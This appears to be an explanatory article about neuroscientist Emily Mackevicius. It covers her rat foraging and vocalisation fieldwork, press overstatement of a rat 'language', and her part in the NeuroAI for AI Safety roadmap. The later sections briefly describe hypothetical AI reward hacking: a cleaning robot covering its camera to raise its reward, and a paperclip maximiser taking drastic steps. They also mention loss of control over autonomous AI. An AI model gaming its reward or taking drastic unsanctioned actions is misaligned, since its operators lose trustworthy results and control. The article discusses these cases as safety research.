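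Rats prefer to forage in the evening and in shadow, but thermal cameras can pick up their body heat, even through some of the undergrowth. Batenkov and the team trained an image-recognition program to find the rats in each frame, using 40 frames that they had labelled by hand. They then analysed a ten-minute video of a group that Peterson estimated at about 20 rats. The video yielded 201 tracklets, each of which follows one rat from when the software detects it until the software loses track of it. There were more tracklets than rats because a rat that leaves the picture and comes back starts a new one.

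The camera looked down at an angle, which made nearby rats appear larger. The team corrected for this with a probabilistic program, written in Pyro, that assumes the rats run on flat ground and are roughly spherical. On flat ground, a rat's vertical position in the picture shows how far away it is, and a rat twice as far away covers a quarter of the area. The program inferred the camera's angle and each rat's relative size from all the tracks together. It also picked out a squirrel, about twice the size of a rat.

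Larger rats moved faster. Between the quarter of tracklets with the largest rats and the quarter with the smallest, the difference in speed had a reported probability of about one in seven million of arising by chance. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because it treats each tracklet as a separate animal when some came from the same rat. The method may also have contributed to the link, because if the software places a rat too far away, it overestimates both the animal's size and its speed.

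Occasionally, many rats ran at once, and those that joined in tended to be larger. This partly reflects the fact that larger rats were faster in general, because the team identified these moments by counting the rats above a certain speed. Peterson told Khaled that the big rats ran first and the small ones followed, and that the young might be learning what to fear. He called the idea "very speculative". The published comparison covers which rats took part, but not which ran first.

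Even the rats' ages are uncertain, because the researchers didn't catch or tag any animals and could only guess age from size. In an interview with The Transmitter, Peterson said the team saw very few juveniles. In Scientific American's *New York City's Rats Have a Secret Nightlife*, Mackevicius said the smaller rats were probably juveniles learning to forage, and the article describes younger rats going out together in groups of up to 20.

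The team also built three-dimensional models of the sites from ordinary handheld video and measured where each scene was open and where it offered cover. Rats avoid open ground, so such maps could explain where they go, but the study did not relate the maps to the rats' movements. Mackevicius's foraging method would need that step because it requires information about an animal's surroundings to infer what the animal wants.

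### The calls, and the "secret language"

Rats call at frequencies too high for people to hear. In laboratories, researchers associate calls at around 22 kHz with danger or distress and calls at around 50 kHz with food, play and other good things. Laboratory rats eat less when they hear the 22 kHz call.

In Harlem, Peterson saw a rat jump into a bag of rubbish and held his microphone towards it. The rat made a long series of calls near 22 kHz while it looked for food, then came out with some and ran off. Peterson and colleagues found no earlier report of a rat making this call while foraging. They suggested that it might signal a possible threat in an unpredictable place, even when the rat has noticed no danger. Peterson also thinks that rats might use calls to keep track of one another's positions, as children do in the game Marco Polo. One observation isn't enough to choose between these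 explanations, but it shows that rats also make the 22 kHz call outside the situations in which laboratories have recorded it.

The city calls were also consistently shorter than calls reported in a large survey of the scientific literature. The comparison used calls from six scenes, including a fight near some bins and a rat looking out of its burrow. Street noise might have hidden the faint start or end of some calls, making them seem shorter. The researchers wrote that they had analysed only a small amount of data, and that finding out what the calls are for will take more recordings, in more settings and over longer periods. They also want to tag individual rats to follow the same animals and groups over time.

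Press coverage went well beyond this. Journalists wrote of a "secret language", a phrase Mackevicius herself used when she spoke to Scientific American. She may have meant only that people can't hear the calls, but "language" suggests that they carry meanings a listener could translate. In *The Chatterbox Rats of Manhattan*, published in Der Spiegel, Hecking and Schadwinkel (2025) wrote that the team was working to decode the language. They also reported that city rats were far more talkative than laboratory rats, though the study compared the length and pitch of the calls, not how often the rats made them. Peterson told Khaled that he couldn't say with any certainty what the rats were talking about.

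NDTV's *New York City Rats Are Highly Social With Their Own Neighbourhood Accents* credits the study with discovering accents and friendships, but the preprint reports neither. The claim about accents may have come from Peterson's doctoral work, which found that gerbil families have their own dialects. In the subway, the researchers had measured only the background noise, which was about 12 decibels louder than in the park, and they said they hoped to test whether the rats adjust to it. Noticias Ambientales' *New York rats already have their own language* nevertheless reports that the rats raise their voices there. Mackevicius did see rat calls that registered louder than a passing ambulance in one recording, but the microphone was probably only a couple of metres from the rat.

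### Towards stations across cities

The same four authors presented the fieldwork again in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Their abstract, *Toward Multimodal Models of Animal Communication*, contains no new findings about rats. Peterson, Batenkov and colleagues describe the New York work as preparation for a larger project that would combine sound, movement and surroundings in models that could apply to any species.

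Basis has since described a practical version in *Postdoctoral Fellow, Collaborative Intelligent Systems*, an advertisement for a researcher whom Mackevicius would mentor. It refers to a network of "behavioral weather stations" monitoring social species across cities. The programme would use audio, video, environmental and genetic data to study everything from a single foraging decision to ecological and evolutionary change across a whole city. Permanent stations would address the shortage of data. They could also help with pest control by showing where rats are gathering and how they respond when a city changes its rubbish collection.

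By October 2026 the work had extended to Boston. infonews.co.nz's *NPMA Pest World 2026 UPDATE* (2026), written by a pest-control company, describes a talk that Peterson gave to the industry in Texas about fieldwork in Boston and Manhattan. He had placed cameras and microphones above known rat runs, and software mapped the routes the animals used. The company also wrote that the software could predict the precise layout of burrows. That would be a remarkable result, but an enthusiastic conference report by a pest-control company is thin evidence for it. The phrase "secret language" appeared again that month in the headline of CBS News' *How scientists in Boston are using AI to decipher the secret language of rats*.

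Recordings alone will not show why a rat calls. Peterson would like a "research dumpster" with cameras and microphones, where he could change the food and see whether the calls change. Mackevicius has a grant from the Wild Animal Initiative for her team to test whether the signs of emotion used in laboratory rats, such as calls, posture and surface temperature, also work for city rats. The team will then look for features of the surroundings that go with good or bad experiences. The rat in the rubbish bag shows why the test has to come first. If a city rat makes the 22 kHz call while finding food, counting those calls may not measure distress.

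## Her public statements on AI and the joint paper on AI safety

Mackevicius has said far less in public about AI than about birds and rats. Her fullest remarks on AI are in the 2025 interview with Heavybit. She also appeared in 2024 on *Knowledge Distillation*, a podcast hosted by Helen Byrne of the chip company Graphcore. The show notes for her episode, "Neuroscience and AI with Basis co-founder Emily Mackevicius", link to her papers on song, barcodes and the successor representation, to ChiRho, and to a Basis dashboard on city policy, but not to anything on AI safety.

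### What she has said herself

Mackevicius sees AI partly as a research tool. She told Heavybit that researchers relied on laboratory studies of animals partly because they couldn't measure behaviour outdoors in enough detail, and that computer vision now lets them do so.

She also thinks AI systems are coming to resemble brains in that they combine parts with different jobs. A deep network used to correspond to a single part of the brain, such as the early visual system, but developers now connect networks so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. She compared the result to joining a brain area that perceives with one that remembers (the hippocampus) and one that learns from reward (the basal ganglia). The parts are alike only in what they do, since an AI system can have a memory without using anything like a chickadee's barcodes.

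Her interest in groups extends to people. She said that humans evolved dealing with few others and now deal with enormous numbers, often in ways that encourage them to follow the crowd. She suggested rethinking voting and prediction systems but didn't propose a particular design. She cited open-source software, whose contributors review each other's code, as a kind of collaboration that already works.

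She was "pretty optimistic" that AI tools could help with the hardest social problems, though she expected some trouble along the way. She worried about their energy use. She said she was no expert, but she wanted people to apply large models to targeted problems and "not just use them like crazy". Because brains need far less energy, she thought engineers could make the models more efficient. The brain proves that intelligence can run on little energy, but not that it can do so on today's chips.

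Mackevicius does not appear to have commented publicly on AI escaping human control, how soon very capable AI will arrive, or regulation. The Heavybit interviewer didn't ask her about any of these.

Mackevicius said that you can specify an AI system by its cost function, which is "basically your values". People who have never studied computer science can therefore debate what a system should do, and more of them can build one now that language models can write code.

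Suppose a city uses software to compare housing plans, and residents agree that it should keep both rents and commutes low:

cost = average monthly rent in dollars + β × average commute in minutes

Plan A leads to rents of $2,000 and commutes of 40 minutes, and plan B to rents of $1,900 and commutes of 60 minutes. The software ranks B higher if β, the number of dollars in rent that a minute of commuting is worth, is below 5, and A higher if it is above 5. Anyone can argue about that value, so up to this point the example supports Mackevicius. But a plan that drives out the residents with the longest commutes would also score well, because the average commute falls when they leave. Nobody wanted that result, and discussing β is unlikely to reveal it.

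Mackevicius has met a harmless version of this problem in her own research. The seqNMF software could score well on its cost function by producing redundant copies of one sequence, until her team added a penalty. The team could see the fault because they had simulated data with a known answer. People who choose a cost function for a city or a chatbot have no such answer to check against. Her point holds best for small tools with a few measurable goals, while for anything larger, people also need to examine what the system does.

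AI safety researchers call this the specification problem, and it is one of three that Mackevicius and her co-authors took up in 2024.

### The roadmap and her part in it

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. The work was led by Patrick Mineault of the Amaranth Foundation, which funds research on neuroscience and longevity. The first version, from November 2024, has fourteen authors and seven proposals. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory joined as an author for the April 2025 version and added an eighth proposal. Mackevicius and three other authors, Eli Bingham, Zenna Tavares and Karen Schroeder, are from Basis.

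The joint paper focuses mainly on future AI systems that act on their own, and it lists losing control of such systems among the dangers. Mackevicius co-wrote the paper, and this is the closest she has come to a public position on AI takeover. But co-authoring a survey of about 100 pages doesn't show how likely she thinks a takeover is.

They take their three aims from a framework that DeepMind, the AI company, published in 2018:

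- **Robustness:** the system copes with unfamiliar or hostile conditions, or at least fails safely. Today a change to a photo too small for people to notice can make a model label a chihuahua as a microwave.
- **Specification:** the system does what people meant, not just what they literally asked for.
- **Assurance:** people can check that the system works as intended, for instance by examining its internal workings.

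Some of the proposals would serve all three aims by simulating a whole mind, which the table lists as "simulation".

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory digital twins | Train models to predict how sensory neurons respond, then copy what makes animal perception reliable | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Simulate a brain from recordings of its activity and the animal's behaviour, and give it a virtual body | Simulation |
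| Biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and the properties of its cells | Simulation |
| Better cognitive architectures | Model human thought with probabilistic programs and large AI models | Simulation, assurance |
| Brain data for training | Adjust AI systems using recordings of brain activity | Specification, robustness |
| The brain's cost functions | Find out what brains learn to optimise, and give AI suitable versions | Specification |
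| Interpretability | Use neuroscientists' methods to examine artificial networks | Assurance |
| Evolutionary curriculum (2025) | Train AI on tasks in roughly the order in which animals evolved the abilities | Specification |

The paper credits its section on cognitive architectures to six people: the four from Basis, Julian Jara-Ettinger of Yale and Marcelo Mattar of New York University. Their names are in alphabetical order, so it is unclear how much each of them wrote. Mackevicius shares responsibility for the section, but no single argument in it can safely be attributed to her.

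### Building a model of human thought

The six contributors begin by arguing that, because AI developers try out many models and keep those with the best scores, they have become much better at building powerful systems than at predicting how the systems will fail. The contributors would rather build a cognitive architecture, a formal theory of how a mind represents what it knows, updates that knowledge, reasons and acts. Its modules are separate, so researchers can check each one on its own.

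Mineault and colleagues argue that people explore the world fairly safely because of inductive biases, or built-in assumptions (for example, that an object still exists when it is out of sight). Researchers have written down such assumptions only for small demonstrations, so Mineault and colleagues want machines to learn them from data on human behavior.

To collect the data, the contributors would choose tasks that require broad abilities, that people do much better than AI, and that can be given to people and machines in the same form. One example is ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. A machine receives each puzzle as a grid of numbers, and a person sees the same grid with a colour for each number. Researchers would record people's choices, eye movements and brain activity, including when a task suddenly changes. They would also study animals, because birds and rodents solve problems without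 language or human culture.

The gap between people and machines is a poor long-term guide, though. Language models were still below human level on ARC when the team wrote the paper, but AI systems have since largely solved many benchmarks that were hard for them then. A high score also doesn't show that a system thinks like a person. The team notes that a program that mastered Atari games played them very differently from humans.

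The plan also needs a new programming language, which is the part closest to what Basis already does. The contributors would extend probabilistic programming so that a program can call on a large AI model for steps that nobody can write by hand. They would also describe tasks as programs, including what an agent can sense, what it can change and what earns it a reward. For example, a cleaning robot might get a reward whenever its camera shows no dirt. The program would represent dirt on the floor and dirt in the picture separately, so a researcher could change one line to make the robot cover its camera, then run the program again. The reward would go up while the floor stayed dirty, revealing the fault before anyone builds the robot. This only works if the researcher thought to include the camera in the program.

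Three large models would then do work that experts now do by hand. If people were searching a field for buried coins, for example, a behavioural model would predict where each person will dig next. A cognitive model would generate a short program that could explain the digging, perhaps one in which the searcher believes that coins lie in clusters. An inference model would compute what follows from that program, trading accuracy against effort much as a person with limited time would.

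Mackevicius and her colleagues did a small version of this by hand in their study of foraging birds, but they chose the list of possible motives themselves, whereas the cognitive model would have to generate it. The model would also share a limitation of the bird study, because a program that fits what people do may not reflect how they think.

The contributors think the system is feasible with today's technology, but they list three difficulties: good behavioural and brain data are expensive, the models need a lot of computing power, and the language would take as much engineering as PyTorch, a widely used tool for building neural networks. They consider these risks mostly independent.

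That seems too generous. The behavioural model would supply some of the training data for the cognitive model, which would supply some for the inference model, so errors in one could spread to the next. All three difficulties are also about money and effort. None concerns whether an AI system with human-like biases would be safer, which the proposal depends on.

The proposal is also in some tension with a preference that the six contributors state at the start of the paper, for methods that improve safety without drastically increasing what AI can do. They want systems that are "qualitatively safer and more capable", and they deliberately pick tasks at which AI lags behind people, so if they succeed, AI will be better at those tasks.

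### Rewards that animals learn

Mackevicius told Heavybit that AI developers are starting to get creative about rewards, as people and songbirds already are. In the roadmap's section on cost functions, Mineault and colleagues similarly present the songbird that judges its own singing as a well-understood case of a reward that an animal isn't born with. They suggest that people may come to value money or a style of art in a similar way, when the cortex learns to recognise something and passes a signal to much older reward circuits. Mackevicius may well have supplied this passage, but the roadmap doesn't credit the section to anyone.

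For safety, learned rewards are a mixed blessing. A machine that came up with its own might settle on something its makers would hate. The authors hope to find the inborn drives that keep human rewards within bounds, and to copy the useful ones. Many of these drives fade once satisfied, as thirst does. A standard example in AI safety is a machine that has the sole goal of making paperclips and turns everything, people included, into paperclips. With a drive that fades, it might stop when it had enough. (It might still take drastic steps to make sure it never ran short.)

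Finding the brain's cost functions is hard. Researchers often train artificial networks on different goals and check which network best predicts brain activity. Mineault and colleagues found that vision models' scores on nine sets of brain data had barely changed in six years. They also describe an experiment in which people who spoke only English listened to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted the listeners' brain activity equally well. The listeners were not translating from German, so a good match is weak evidence about what a brain is optimizing.

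### Whether humans are a safe model

The joint paper raises the objection that humans fight wars, favour their own kind and fall for manipulation, and answers that researchers should copy only what is useful, such as reliable perception, cooperation and the ability to understand other minds. One co-author gives the same answer in the *Transmitter* article "Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?", but concedes that scientists poorly understand many of the abilities that matter most. For instance, they don't know why people see through the altered photos that confuse machines, or how people balance competing rewards.

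Selective copying makes sense when researchers know which computation produces the trait they want. It is harder to combine with the plan for cognitive architectures, because the point of that plan is to acquire biases that nobody has managed to write down. A model that learns to predict human behaviour will learn people's caution with strange objects along with their distrust of strangers. Researchers would have to separate the two afterwards by reading and editing the programs the cognitive model writes, so the answer to the objection relies on one of the most speculative parts of the plan.

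### Whether neuroscience is fast enough

Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. The computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. They accept that AI is advancing much faster, and call for large investments in tools and data. They think that with enough money, engineers could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years.

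The mismatch looks no smaller now. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has since reported that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Even if neuroscientists met the paper's target, they would take two years to double their electrode recordings.

Progress in recording neurons or building AI doesn't show how soon anyone will make AI safer. Better AI could help with some of the roadmap, for example by writing much of the programming language that the six contributors want. Researchers can also collect a lot of data on human behaviour online, without electrodes, but experiments on living brains are harder to speed up. According to the roadmap's projections, a good model of how neurons in V4, one of the macaque's visual areas, respond to natural images would take about 26 hours of recording, and a single session with current electrodes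 lasts four hours at most.

Their other answer is that better tools would be worth having anyway, because they would speed up neuroscience and the development of medical devices. That is probably true, but it is a better argument to make to a medical funder than to one that cares mainly about AI safety, and they wrote the roadmap partly for AI safety funders.

In an earlier LessWrong forum discussion, *ai researchers announce neuroai agenda*, a commenter expressed a more basic doubt. The commenter argued that developers had got much further than sceptics expected by making simple systems bigger, while insights from neuroscience mattered less and less. The comment is about how people will build advanced AI, not how they might make it safe, but it still bears on the roadmap because a carefully checked cognitive architecture won't protect people if companies build their most powerful systems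 some other way.

### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of the roadmap. *BIRD* (2025) and *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) cite it. The first is about passing behaviour from one AI model to another through the structure of their internal representations, and the second is about the consequences of a poor match between language models and brains. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) makes a related case for safer and more interpretable AI. It recommends adding actions, layered structure and episodic memory, the memory for single events that Mackevicius studied in chickadees.

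*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap from a US National Science Foundation workshop, emphasizes capability rather than safety. It identifies three gaps in what AI can do: AI systems can't interact with the physical world, they learn in ways that leave them brittle, and they use too much energy and data. Mackevicius had raised the energy problem herself.
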